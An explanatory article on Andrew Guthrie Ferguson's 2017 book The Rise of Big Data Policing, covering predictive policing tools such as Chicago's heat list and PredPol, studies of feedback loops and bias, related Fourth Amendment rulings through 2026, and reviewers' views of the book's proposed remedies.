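# Andrew Guthrie Ferguson's The Rise of Big Data Policing (2017): its arguments, reception and record

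## What does the book say police do with data?

*The Rise of Big Data Policing* is Andrew Guthrie Ferguson's book about how data and algorithms were changing police work in the United States. Ferguson, an American law professor and former public defender, uses "big data policing" to mean police use of large linked datasets and algorithms to predict crime, watch the streets and investigate. New York University Press published the book in October 2017, when Ferguson taught at the University of the District of Columbia's law school. He has since moved to George Washington University. In 2018 the book won a PROSE Award, an American prize for scholarly publishing, in the law category.

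Before writing this book for a wider public, Ferguson wrote about the subject for lawyers. GW Law's *Ferguson, Andrew* (2025), a list of publications, includes his articles on crime mapping from 2011, predictive policing from 2012 and big data as a ground for suspicion from 2015. He dedicated the book to the police, citizens and advocates who want to improve policing.

The book opens with two chapters on the growth of data collection and why police found data attractive. Four chapters then cover whom police target, where they patrol, when they respond and how they investigate. The next four cover categories of data, mostly named after colours. "Black data" is police data that is opaque and racially coded and that distorts the law; "blue data" is data about the police themselves; "bright data" means using the same risk data to find remedies that need not involve the police. The last of these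 chapters covers "data holes", the crimes and people missing from police records. A conclusion puts questions to police chiefs. In a review, *Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, The Rise of Big Data Policing*, Hatrick (2019) praised this order for making the subject accessible to newcomers.

### Why departments wanted it

Police adopted these tools partly because the 2008 recession had cut their budgets, and a chief could easily defend a tool that promised to place fewer officers better. *Policing Predictive Policing* (Ferguson, 2017), a law review article that covers much of the same ground as the book, quotes George Gascón, then San Francisco's police chief, making this case. Federal grants and admiring press coverage also helped. Police had also used statistics to direct their work before the software existed. New York's police ran CompStat, a system of crime statistics and maps that commanders had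 to answer for in regular meetings, and William Bratton, who had championed it there, brought the approach to Los Angeles when he became chief.

Politics mattered as much. After a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014, protests spread across the country, and federal investigators examined misconduct in several departments. Data looked like a solution because it seemed neutral about race. The Marshall Project's *Policing the Future* (2016) describes a police substation in Jennings, near Ferguson, where commanders had set up a war room during the protests. In December 2015, officers in the same room discussed HunchLab, a crime-forecasting program they had begun to try.

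In *Shuck the Police*, a review of the book, Greenfield (2018) wrote that algorithms appealed to local governments because they hoped nobody could plausibly accuse an algorithm of racism. Ferguson disputes that the algorithms are neutral but does not treat this hope as mere public relations. In an article for Time in the month the book was published, he allowed that law-abiding people tired of racial profiling might welcome an objective measure, since it could lower police suspicion of many of them.

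Motherboard's *Minority Retort* cites a survey by the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank of police executives, in which 38 percent of departments said they already used predictive software and 70 percent expected to adopt it within two to five years. Ferguson thinks the word "prediction" overstates what the software does. He argues in the law review article that departments had bought something closer to a weather forecast, a ranking of risky places or people to use alongside what officers already knew.

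### Who: the heat list

Person-based prediction means scoring individuals by their estimated risk of committing or suffering violence. The reasoning comes from public health. A small group accounts for much of a city's gun violence, and one shooting tends to lead to another as the victim's friends or fellow gang members take revenge. Police who can see the pattern may be able to interrupt it through "focused deterrence", in which officers, prosecutors and local figures tell a few people directly that they know who is behind the violence and that it has to stop.

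Chicago built the best-known example, the Strategic Subject List, which almost everyone called the heat list. In *Beyond Data-Driven Policing*, a passage from the book printed in *American Scientist*, Ferguson (2017) explains that Miles Wernick of the Illinois Institute of Technology designed its algorithm, which turned 11 variables into a score from 1 to 500. The police kept the formula secret, but the reported variables included criminal history, arrests, parole status and whether police had identified the person as a gang member. The article in *Time* lists arrests for violence, weapons or drugs; age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher; shootings or assaults in which the person was the victim; and whether the person's criminal activity was rising or falling.

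The list began with the roughly 400 people at highest risk, and the book gives its targets as 1,400 young men. By October 2017 the police were scoring everyone they arrested and had scored almost 400,000 people.

Police visited some people with high scores at home. A senior officer came with a social worker and somebody from the neighbourhood, such as a football coach or a pastor, and handed over a "custom notification letter". It set out what the police knew about the person's arrests and associates, and the prosecution and sentence that might follow any further violence. The social worker was there because the original plan included help with changing course. Ferguson complains that this help was often not funded, and that without it "the algorithm just became a targeting mechanism for police".

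Officers who had planned no visit also saw the score, because it came up automatically on the computer when they ran the name of someone they had stopped. Ferguson told Chicago magazine that an officer who sees a 500 will be more careful and may use more force, and might even be wise to do so. But the number is ambiguous, because the police department's own order defined the list as a ranking of potential victims as well as offenders. Ferguson asks whether the formula adequately separated people who might get shot from people who might shoot. If it did not, an officer could easily read a likely victim's score during a stop as a warning about a gunman.

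New Orleans followed a similar analysis with city services as well as policing. Palantir, a technology company that began with software for tracking terrorists, combined the city's police reports, emergency calls, probation and jail records, gang databases and ballistics with the locations of schools, liquor stores and streetlights. Analysts identified 2,916 people as most likely to become homicide victims. Police and prosecutors went after gang members, as in Chicago, but the city also paid for mediators and job training, and its public works department repaired streetlights.

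### Where: PredPol's boxes

Police use place-based prediction to identify small areas where certain crimes are likely, so that they can send patrols there. Ferguson's main example is PredPol, a company later renamed Geolitica. It grew out of work that Jeffrey Brantingham of UCLA and George Mohler of Santa Clara University did with the Los Angeles police.

They sensibly started with burglary, car theft and theft from cars. People tend to report these crimes, so the records are fairly complete. Criminologists had also found a "near repeat effect", in which the risk to nearby houses rises for a few weeks after a burglary, because the same burglar returns or because the houses share the same weakness. PredPol's software took in the type, place and time of past crimes and, according to e-flux's *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops*, ran them through equations modelled on those for earthquake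 aftershocks. Jabri, a researcher whom PredPol gave access to its site, writes that for every shift the program estimated the risk in each small square of the city, typically 500 feet by 500 feet, and marked the squares with the highest risk as boxes on a map.

Officers got the map at roll call or on a screen in the car. They were to drive through the boxes when they had no call to answer. In theory, this was enough, because a thief who saw a patrol car would give up. Ferguson notes that better lighting might have the same effect.

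Other products used more information. Risk Terrain Modeling, from Rutgers University, uses features of the area as well as past crimes. For armed robbery, these features include bars, bus stops, banks and places where people deal drugs. HunchLab added weather, holidays and sporting events to crime history. Vendors soon offered forecasts of shootings and robberies too. Ferguson argues that the research behind the burglary forecasts was fairly rigorous, but that no equivalent research supported forecasts of violent crime.

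The book tells a much-repeated story about officers who were told to patrol the predicted area, or box, and "never left", so their department had to start a campaign urging them to "think outside the box". The Washington Free Beacon's review, *Which Algorithm Watches the Watchmen?*, sets the story in San Francisco, which is almost certainly wrong. Ferguson's law review article attributes it to Susan Merritt, the chief information officer of the San Francisco police, who was repeating what she had heard about Los Angeles, and Motherboard reported that San Francisco had no plans to use such software. The anecdote is therefore second-hand, though it fits a plausible worry about what happens when supervisors can measure time spent in a box.

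Better evidence comes from Shreveport, Louisiana, where RAND, a research organisation, studied a predictive policing experiment and interviewed the officers, who had begun to act more like detectives. They stopped people in the predicted areas for minor violations, ran their names through databases, arrested those with warrants or significant records, and politely asked the rest what they knew about local property crime. They were using burglary forecasts as a reason to question people who happened to be in the area. In Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to use PredPol, a patrol officer by contrast learned nothing new from the predicted area, a busy street where everyone already knew that thieves broke into cars.

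### When: cameras and plate readers

The chapter on "when" covers information that police receive during an event or can replay afterwards. The book opens in a Los Angeles police command centre with a wall of screens. After a 911 call about a possible gang fight, staff dispatch patrol cars, track them on a live map and send details about the fight to the officers' phones before they arrive.

In Manhattan, linked street cameras feed the Domain Awareness System, the New York police's surveillance network. In *The Legal Risks of Big Data Policing*, Ferguson (2018) writes that staff can watch events live or rewind the recording once they learn that something has happened. Rewinding is the bigger change because an officer on a corner sees one street and forgets most of it, whereas a stored recording lets detectives go back to people whom nobody suspected at the time. The technology can also direct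 attention by itself. Greenfield highlights the book's account of "automated suspicion algorithms", which flag gestures, such as people repeatedly passing small objects to each other, as possible drug dealing.

Automated licence-plate readers do something similar for cars. A camera photographs each passing plate, and the system logs the place and time and checks the number against a list of wanted vehicles. A match gives an officer a reason to look for that car right away, though sometimes the camera has misread the plate and the match is false. The system can also keep the numbers that match nothing, and with enough readers those records show where a driver has been.

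### How: searches that link people

In Los Angeles, software from Palantir combined these records. Ferguson describes a detective who has only a robbery suspect's first name and physical description. The detective types them in, and the system returns possible suspects with their ages, addresses, tattoos, gang affiliations and vehicles. Matching the known details cuts the list to a few people. A plate reader has photographed a car belonging to one of them, a witness recognises the car, and police make an arrest. This is the book's most favourable case for the technology, and the clues would have been nearly useless with paper records.

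The system depends on officers to keep adding data. In a program called Operation LASER, Los Angeles police used risk scores to label people "chronic offenders" and sent patrol officers bulletins about them. Officers then sought these people out and filled in a field interview card for each encounter, recording the location, who else was there, and details such as the person's car and home. Once the card is in the database, a shared address, car or phone number is enough to connect two people. Ferguson observes that the links include criminal associates "and others". A cousin who lends someone a car can enter the network without having done anything wrong.

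Kansas City's version shows how fast such a network grows. Analysts there started with suspects in murders, shootings and other serious assaults, then added everyone police had arrested or stopped with them, and then the associates of those associates. Police invited more than 120 people to meetings in April 2013, and 38 came. They heard an offer of social services and a threat of severe punishment for further violence. A federal prosecutor told of a man in the program who got 15 years after police caught him with a bullet in his pocket.

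### The Fourth Amendment and reasonable suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. To arrest someone, police need "probable cause", meaning good grounds to believe that the person has committed a crime. To stop someone briefly on the street, they need only "reasonable suspicion", which is more than a hunch and must rest on specific facts that point to involvement in crime. Judges look at the circumstances as a whole, and in *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000) the Supreme Court allowed officers to count a stop's location in a high-crime area as one factor.

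A predicted box is much like a high-crime area, with a computer forecast to support the label. In *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, Ferguson (2012) concluded that under existing law such forecasts would significantly affect whether a stop was legal. If an officer goes to a box marked for car theft and sees a man peering into parked cars, the forecast makes it easier to justify stopping him. The same behaviour a few streets away might not be enough. A high heat list score could likewise make a borderline stop legal. Ferguson argues that if nobody outside the police can check how accurate the forecast or score is, a faulty one could weaken constitutional protection in parts of a city without anyone knowing.

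Cameras and plate readers raise a different problem because police can usually use them without stopping anyone. American courts have traditionally held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their public movements. Ferguson asks whether that rule can still hold when a city's cameras, combined with facial recognition, can follow someone for a whole day, including to a health clinic or a political meeting.

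## What is "black data", and does the argument hold?

Ferguson uses "black data" to describe three problems he finds in every big data policing system. In *Illuminating Black Data Policing* (2018), he argues that the systems are opaque because their formulas are complicated and companies keep them secret. He also argues that the data reflects a history of policing that fell hardest on minority neighbourhoods, and that constitutional rules judges developed for small amounts of information stop working when police have a great deal of it.

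Greenfield objected to using "black" to mean both a machine whose workings nobody can see and the racism hidden inside it, and found the double meaning unfortunate as well as confusing. Ferguson's own lists of the word's meanings support this objection. In an excerpt Ferguson adapted from the book for Gizmodo, "black" means opaque, fashionable and legally distorting, and he mentions race only when he discusses the consequences.

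The three claims are also independent of one another. A department could publish its formula and still use skewed arrest records, or keep the formula secret and use only murder records.

Opacity is the easiest part to check, and it varies between tools. It was a fair description of the heat list while Chicago's police kept the formula secret. It fits PredPol less well, because the researchers behind it had published enough of their method for outsiders to run it on other data. Publishing a formula would do little about the broader problem Greenfield raises, which is that the public does not understand these tools well enough to regulate them.

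### How a skewed record sustains itself

Police records count the offences that police learn about, which depend partly on where officers spend their time. Greenfield notes that white, black and Latino Americans smoke marijuana at similar rates, but police charge them with possession at very different rates. Leaving race out of the software does not remove the difference. Selbst (2018), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, argues that such software can discriminate even when a department acts in good faith, because other facts in the data can stand in for race.

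Ferguson also worries that a forecast can make an old skew in police records permanent. Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of drug dealing, far more than police ever record. Because of past patrols, the records show 60 offences in A and 40 in B. Suppose also that patrols record 100 new offences a month in total, wherever they go.

If the department divides its patrols according to the records, A gets 60 percent of the officers, and they record 60 of the 100 new offences. The totals become 120 and 80. A's share stays at 60 percent however long the process runs. The new data seems to confirm the forecast every month, although the districts are identical.

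If the department sends every patrol to the top district, all 100 new offences come from A. A's share of the total rises to 80 percent after one month and 96 percent after nine, while B appears almost free of crime.

Reports from residents weaken the loop. Suppose half of the 100 new records now come from residents, who report 25 offences in each district, and the department plans each month from the previous month's records alone. If patrols are divided in proportion to those records, A's share falls from 60 percent to 55, then 52.5, and continues towards 50. But if all the patrols still go to the top district, A supplies 75 of every 100 new records indefinitely. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Danielle Ensign and colleagues (2018) used a more general mathematical model and similarly found that residents' reports reduce the runaway effect but do not remove it. They proposed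 giving less weight to offences that officers discover in places where the software was already likely to send them.

A forecast may also affect what officers notice when they arrive. An officer who knows the computer has marked a street may read ordinary behaviour there as a sign of crime, and any arrest that follows goes back into the data.

### Oakland, Los Angeles and Bogotá

Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, tested the argument on drug offences in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a statistical model of the city's population. They estimated that drug use was fairly evenly spread across Oakland, but police records showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as in the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on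 the police records for each day of 2011. If officers had followed its predictions, black residents would have been about twice as likely as white residents to be under targeted patrol. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would discover 20 percent more crime in the places the program picked, it predicted crime there with steadily increasing confidence.

This is good evidence about what happens when such a program learns from drug arrests. However, it was a simulation, and PredPol's standard forecasts were for burglary and car crime, which police usually hear about from victims. In the Gizmodo excerpt, Ferguson concedes that records of homicide, burglary, car theft, sexual assaults by strangers and assaults causing serious injury are fairly accurate, and that it makes sense for police to rely on data in these cases. He may overestimate the accuracy of burglary records, since in the US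 Bureau of Justice Statistics' victim surveys from the late 2010s, households had reported about four in five car thefts but only around half of burglaries.

A field trial in Los Angeles came closer to real use. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, whose research had led to PredPol, and his colleagues analysed an experiment in three police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers were given boxes to patrol that had been chosen by either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. The researchers found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between the two kinds of day. Across whole divisions, arrests fell or stayed level on the algorithm's days. There were more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes than inside the analysts', but those boxes also had more crime, and after adjusting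 for that the researchers found that arrests were lower or unchanged.

The trial is evidence against the claim that PredPol made arrests more racially unequal than they already were. It cannot show whether they were unequal to begin with, because the analysis used the same police records and may have the same skew. It also measured arrests, so it would have missed a rise in stops that didn't lead to arrests. Brantingham and his co-author George Mohler had a stake in the company, though random assignment makes it harder for that to have affected the result.

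Nil-Jana Akpinar, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021), in *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, studied what happens if a program uses only victims' reports. They simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using a survey that asked residents of each district whether they had been victims and whether they had told the police. They then gave the reported crimes to a model of the same type as PredPol's. In one district where few victims reported crimes, the model found only about 20 percent of the real hot spots. In another, where many did, it predicted about 20 percent more hot spots than there were.

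So removing arrests from the data stops the simplest form of the loop but leaves a different error. The Bogotá model sent too few patrols to poor or distrustful areas where people had given up on calling the police.

In *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, the journalists Aaron Sankin, Dhruv Mehrotra and colleagues (2021) obtained and analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police agencies. The neighbourhoods with few predictions tended to be whiter and better off. This does not by itself prove that the software was wrong, because the other neighbourhoods may have had more crime. But it does show that people in poorer, less white neighbourhoods tended to bear more of the burden of extra patrols, whatever the cause.

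### Who and what is missing

Ferguson's best example of a "data hole", a gap in police records, is about class. Most people on Chicago's heat list were men between 18 and 25, the same age as many university students. Students also take drugs, steal, fight and commit sexual assaults. But a call to campus security leads to a disciplinary hearing, whereas a call to the police can lead to a prosecution and a permanent entry in a database. People with money can stay out of police records in other ways too, such as by paying for private space that police cameras don't cover.

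Unreported crimes leave other gaps in the data. People often do not report abuse by a relative, gang members may settle matters themselves, and residents of some neighbourhoods expect trouble if they call the police. Ferguson cites a Bureau of Justice Statistics finding that nearly half of violent crimes, about 3.4 million a year, went unreported. Poor record-keeping adds to the gaps. The United States has 17,876 state and local police agencies, and only 6.1 percent employ 100 or more full-time officers, so most are too small to collect much data or check it properly.

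Ferguson concludes from this that a big data system works "at best" on half of the crime data. That goes too far, because car theft is on his own list of well-recorded crimes, and a forecast of it does not get worse when an assault goes unreported. The stronger point is that a department judging itself by what it can measure will put money into the crimes it can see, and may announce a success while domestic abuse or trafficking continues unseen.

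### Two meanings of a fair score

Eric Siegel, a specialist in predictive analytics who reviewed the book for Big Think, admired it but pointed out that it does not explore a conflict between two definitions of fairness. His example was COMPAS, a program that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked 44.9 percent of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5 percent of the white ones. But among the defendants it marked as higher risk, roughly the same proportion of each group did not reoffend.

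A made-up case shows how both findings can be true. In one group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend. A program flags 60, of whom 40 reoffend. In a second group of 100, 30 will reoffend, and the program flags 30, of whom 20 reoffend. In both groups, two-thirds of the people flagged reoffend. But the program wrongly flags 40 percent of the people in the first group who would not reoffend (20 of 50), compared with 14 percent in the second (10 of 70). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes, adjusting it cannot make all of these error rates equal at once.

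The omission matters for person-based prediction because a vendor and a critic can each cite a correct figure about the same list and reach opposite conclusions. Siegel also points out that the figures count only reoffending that is caught, which strengthens Ferguson's case. If police watch one group more closely, its recorded reoffending rate rises, and a biased program can look accurate.

### When a forecast helps to justify a stop

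The legal part of the argument begins with how little police once knew about strangers. The Supreme Court created the reasonable suspicion standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which a Cleveland detective had watched men he did not know walk repeatedly past a shop window. The case depended on what he saw them do. Selbst borrows Ferguson's description of the standard as a "small data doctrine". Today an officer may be able to look up a stranger's arrests, associates and risk score, and enough of these facts can make a person seem suspicious even when they are doing nothing unusual.

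A crime forecast for an area can also lead to a stop without the officer citing it as a reason. Siegel recounts one of the book's scenarios, in which extra patrols go to a forecast area and an officer has a gut feeling about a black driver. The officer stops the car because its windows are darker than the law allows. The officer was there because of the forecast, which perhaps also encouraged the gut feeling, but a court may never hear about the forecast. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a traffic violation makes such a stop lawful whatever the officer's real motive.

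Ferguson does not think judges should ignore the data. In a 2015 review of two law articles for the online law journal Jotwell, Elizabeth Joh contrasted his view with that of another law professor, Michael Rich. Ferguson argued that large datasets could give far more detail than an officer or informant, and might make suspicion more accurate and less dependent on race or neighbourhood. Rich answered that a prediction alone could never be enough, because the law requires someone to weigh all the circumstances and software uses only those in its data. He also warned that defendants would struggle to challenge bad data. Under *Herring v. United States* (2009), courts generally allow evidence that police found through a database error unless the error was at least grossly negligent or part of a pattern.

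The closest a federal appeals court came to this dispute was the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Curry* (2020). Four officers were patrolling a public housing estate in Richmond, Virginia, because it had seen six shootings and two homicides in three months. They heard gunfire, drove towards it and arrived about 35 seconds later. Several men were walking away across a dark field. The officers had no description of a suspect, but they stopped some of the men and shone lights on their hands and waistbands. One of those stopped was Billy Curry, who had been walking normally and holding a phone. The officers found a revolver after a struggle.

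The government conceded that the officers had no reasonable suspicion of Curry but argued that the emergency excused them. The court rejected that argument by nine votes to six. It held that police may stop people without individual suspicion in an emergency only if they act narrowly, on specific information about a known crime and within a controlled area.

The judges argued about predictive policing. Harvie Wilkinson complained in dissent that the majority had "delivered a gut-punch" to it, according to the ABA Journal's *4th Circuit spars over predictive policing*. The Federal Docket's *United States v. Billy Curry Jr* quotes Stephanie Thacker, in the majority, calling the practice "little more than racial profiling writ large". But no algorithm had sent the officers to the estate. And because the government gave up arguing that the officers had reasonable suspicion, the court did not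 have to decide how much a forecast would count towards it. *Curry* limits what police can do when their only grounds are that an area is dangerous. It leaves open Ferguson's harder case, in which a forecast makes a nearly lawful stop lawful.

### Tracking people's movements

Courts have moved much further on surveillance. Eight months after the book appeared, the Supreme Court decided *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court refused, by five votes to four, to apply the older "third-party doctrine", under which people lost constitutional protection for information they had given to a company. It held that people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements, so obtaining such records is a search and generally requires a warrant.

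The ruling soon affected a company the book had described. Persistent Surveillance Systems flew planes over Baltimore in 2020 under a contract with the police. Its cameras took a picture of about 32 square miles every second and recorded around 90 percent of the city for some twelve hours a day. Each person appeared as a single pixel, but analysts could follow that pixel to and from a crime scene and match it with images from street cameras and license plate readers.

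In the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), eight of fifteen judges held that looking at this data was a search and that doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. The planes had stopped flying by then, but the court could still decide the case because the police had kept 14.2 percent of the images, which related to about 200 cases. An independent audit had also found that the police kept all of the images for the first three months and most of them after that, despite promising to delete unused images after 45 days.

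The most recent decision is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerns "geofence" warrants. These require a company to tell police which phones were near a crime scene. Google received its first in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used one to get data on every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the crime. They narrowed the list in stages, and Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

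On June 29, 2026, the Court held that this was a search. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The majority rejected both points, reasoning that even a short record can reveal a great deal and that people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in the ordinary way. Six justices agreed on the result, though Neil Gorsuch reached it by treating the location record as Chatrie's own property.

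They did not decide whether the warrant was valid. The case went back to the Fourth Circuit, which had set it for argument by October 2026, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). Police therefore normally need a warrant for this kind of data but do not yet know what a lawful geofence warrant looks like. They can no longer get the same records from Google, because in July 2025 it began storing them on users' own devices. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that many other apps, such as Starbucks's, still collect locations.

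These rulings answer part of Ferguson's complaint that the law was stuck in an age of small data. Judges have recognised that a database of everyone's movements differs from an officer following one car. But they have done so mainly in cases about phones, and the *Carpenter* majority said it was not questioning ordinary security cameras. The Baltimore decision goes further but binds only federal courts in five states. The Supreme Court has not yet clearly answered Ferguson's question about linked cameras and facial recognition.

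## What remedies does the book propose, and what did reviewers think of them?

Ferguson does not want police to give up data, but in the book's conclusion he puts five questions to any chief considering buying a tool. What risk does the tool address? Can the department defend the data and methods behind it? Can the department defend what officers will do with the results? Can anyone test the tool? Does its use respect the autonomy of the people it affects? Kirkus Reviews, in a starred review, summed these up as questions about racial bias, error and accountability.

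### What a good answer would take

To answer the question about risk, a department has to name a specific problem, and Chicago never quite did. Its heat list mixed likely victims with likely offenders, who need different things from the police. The chief should also know what else might reduce the risk, which Ferguson covers mainly in his chapter on bright data. *Responsible Policing Technologies / Technology Audits*, a checklist from the Policing Project at New York University's law school, includes the question of whether something cheaper or less invasive would do the same job.

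Defending the inputs is harder than showing that the records are accurate. In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, the slides for a talk, Ferguson pointed out that if arrests count towards a person's risk score, police can raise it by arresting the person, whatever he or she has done. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, went further and gave people extra points for appearing in five or more crime reports, even as a witness or victim, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, an academic survey of the field. A department that can defend its inputs can say why each item belongs in the formula and how someone can get a mistake corrected.

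The outputs are what officers do once they have the score or the map. Written limits help but may not be enough. The "chronic offender" bulletins in Los Angeles stated that appearing in one could not be the sole basis for detaining someone, but officers had to work out for themselves what the bulletins were for.

A useful test is one the tool could fail, so the department would have to decide in advance what would count as failure. It would also have to compare the tool with ordinary practice, as the Los Angeles trial did when it set PredPol against human analysts. The police response would need a separate test from the prediction, because a list can correctly identify people in danger even if no one knows how to make them safer. Few departments had done any of this. *Five Ethical Challenges* calls it remarkable how little evidence existed either that these systems were biased or that they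 prevented crime.

Autonomy is the vaguest of the five. At a minimum, people should be able to change their standing through their actions, and to find out how they have been labeled and dispute it. London's Gangs Matrix, a police database of suspected gang members, did poorly by this standard. Before 2019, about 38 percent of the people on it had a violence risk score of zero. People on the list were more than twice as likely as others to be stopped and searched, though this does not prove the listing caused the stops.

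The obvious weakness of the whole list is that the chief who wants the tool also marks the answers.

### Should police publish the algorithm?

Ferguson's solution is for the police chief to answer questions in public at what he calls an "accountability moment". In *The Fragmented Surveillance State* (Slate, 2017), he proposed that local officials explain to residents once each financial year which technologies they have bought and why. Residents would bring in outside experts, such as data scientists and civil liberties lawyers, to help question the officials. He asked readers which surveillance tools their own police used and where they would find out. Few people could answer either question, which he called a "democracy deficit".

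Ferguson cares less about publishing the algorithms themselves. He told Chicago magazine that if Chicago's police released the heat list's algorithm, probably nobody would care, because very few people read algorithms. People want to know whether the system seems fair, and they want someone to explain it to them. He thought that police might lose a small tactical advantage by being open but were losing far more legitimacy by staying secretive. In the book, according to Siegel's review for Big Think, he adds that some companies' business depends on keeping their technology secret, and that patrol officers could not follow a model's inner workings anyway.

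Siegel finds this contradictory, because secrecy makes it harder to hold anyone to account. Officers may not understand a model, but independent analysts would, and they could check whether it was using family background or neighbourhood as a proxy for race. He compares a secret model to an expert witness whom the defence may not cross-examine. The company behind COMPAS disclosed that it used only six of the 137 factors it collected, but did not say which six.

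Siegel is right that somebody outside the department has to be able to check the tool, but that person may not need the formula. ProPublica worked out COMPAS's error rates without it, by comparing defendants' scores with what the defendants later did, and the journalists who studied PredPol worked from its predictions. A formula also doesn't show how officers behave when they see a score. Outsiders most need the scores and the outcomes, which police seldom volunteer. Without them, an accountability moment could easily become an occasion to promote the tool.

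People have often had to sue for police records. *Visible Policing*, an article in the California Law Review, describes such lawsuits as a core technique for exposing investigative methods that would otherwise stay hidden. Ferguson noted that it took a lot of effort just to make the heat list's inputs public.

Ferguson also sees contracts as a partial remedy. Start-ups pitched their products directly to police chiefs, who often did not ask who would own the data. He told Apolitical, a news site for public servants, that the future of the technology would depend on a government lawyer "buried in a bureaucracy somewhere". He worried particularly about body cameras because one company, Axon, had a near monopoly and held huge amounts of footage. In his 2018 article on legal risks, he advised cities to specify in the contract who profits from the data, whom the company tells about a breach, and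 what happens to the records if it goes bankrupt. Cities can follow this advice without waiting for a court or a legislature.

### Blue data: watching the police

In building systems to track the public, police departments also built a good system for tracking themselves. Patrol cars report their location and officers wear cameras. Under the name "blue data," Ferguson proposes using these records, along with records of stops and complaints, to find out which officers and practices cause trouble.

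Oakland is one of his examples. According to the police department's own data, which Greenfield repeats from the book, black men were four times as likely as white men to be handcuffed during a routine traffic stop, and 20 percent of officers did 67 percent of the handcuffing. A chief could look at those officers before retraining everyone, but would first need to compare them with colleagues on similar shifts in similar areas, since some assignments involve many more stops.

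The police in Charlotte, North Carolina, had a warning system meant to identify officers who might use excessive force. It flagged more than half of the patrol force, and the department retired it. Greenfield takes this as proof that police will discard any system that produces unwelcome truths. A less sinister explanation is that a warning about most of the force doesn't help a supervisor decide whom to talk to first. The department also went on to work on a better system with Samuel Carton and colleagues, who reported in *Identifying Police Officers at Risk of Adverse Events* (2016) that the new model correctly flagged about 12 percent more officers than the old system and raised about 32 percent fewer false alarms.

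Greenfield has better evidence for doubting that officers will accept being watched, or behave better when they are. Ferguson told Apolitical that police departments were hardly using the technology this way because of internal resistance. Greenfield cites a large study in which body cameras made virtually no detectable difference to officers' conduct. The study is evidence against the hope that cameras alone will improve behaviour, but it is weaker evidence against blue data, which depends on somebody analysing the recordings and acting on what they find.

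Ferguson argues that officers might welcome the idea, which surprised the sociologist Ivan Shmatko (2020), who reviewed the book for the Canadian Journal of Sociology. The department would study patterns of work instead of looking for individuals to punish, and an officer unsure whether a stop was legal could send live video to a superior and ask. Some officers might like that, but it is difficult to see how the same records could also identify the worst offenders in the department without ever leading to anyone's punishment.

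### Bright data: a remedy without the police

The book ends by predicting that big data will make police better at identifying risk but "will not offer clarity about appropriate remedies". If a map shows that cars keep being stolen from a certain car park, the city can send a patrol or install a light. Ferguson uses the term "bright data" for keeping that choice open. He joked to Chicago magazine that predictive policing might be much better without the policing.

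Most of his examples put existing tools to new uses. Where data shows that a person is at risk, a city could send a social worker instead of a police officer. The algorithms that find crime hot spots could map poverty, so that services go where people need them most. Cameras installed to detect terrorists could help find people who are homeless or in distress. New Orleans had already tried something similar when it used mediators and repaired streetlights.

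Some forecasting methods suit the idea better than others. *Five Ethical Challenges* explains that Risk Terrain Modeling, unlike PredPol, does not predict when a crime will happen, so it is less useful for planning patrols. But it identifies features of a place, some of which a city can change.

However, bright data needs much of the same surveillance. Hatrick notes that Ferguson acknowledges the privacy problems in treating police matters as public health. If social workers and police share a camera system, the police can also use it to find a homeless man whom a social worker has located. He may then avoid both. The sociologist Sarah Brayne, who studied the Los Angeles police, argues that people whom the justice system has marked as suspicious tend to stay away from hospitals, schools and formal jobs. A city that adopted Ferguson's idea would therefore need to keep social workers' records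 from detectives, which would mean giving up some of the linked data that made the idea possible.

### Reviewers who wanted more

Hatrick and Greenfield both think Ferguson comes close to a radical conclusion in the chapter on bright data and then backs away. Hatrick points out that Ferguson traces American policing to slave patrols and treats racism as structural, not as the fault of "a few bad apples", yet never considers abolishing the police. Greenfield reviewed the book together with Alex Vitale's *The End of Policing* (2017), which argues for taking the police out of schools, drug enforcement and much else. He found Ferguson's closing measures "tepid" by comparison: quality checks on data from outside companies, purchasing guidelines, and perhaps a system run by residents to identify abusive officers.

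The complaint is a fair description. A police chief who works through the five questions might decide not to buy a tool but is very unlikely to decide that the city needs fewer police. Even so, Ferguson's argument does not depend on keeping the police as they are. Shmatko concluded from the same chapters that poor black neighbourhoods are overpoliced because politicians chose to deal with poverty through policing, long before police used algorithms. Ferguson leaves readers to decide how far to take that point, which was probably sensible because he wanted police chiefs to read the book.

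The reviewer for the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, also thought the remedies were too small, but for nearly the opposite reason. The reviewer values officers who belong to a neighbourhood and keep order there, an ideal taken from George Kelling and James Wilson's essay "Broken Windows". An officer who knows an area through a map sees it from above and becomes a collector of information for the system. Ferguson's questions would not prevent this, because it could happen even with an accurate, fair and well-tested tool.

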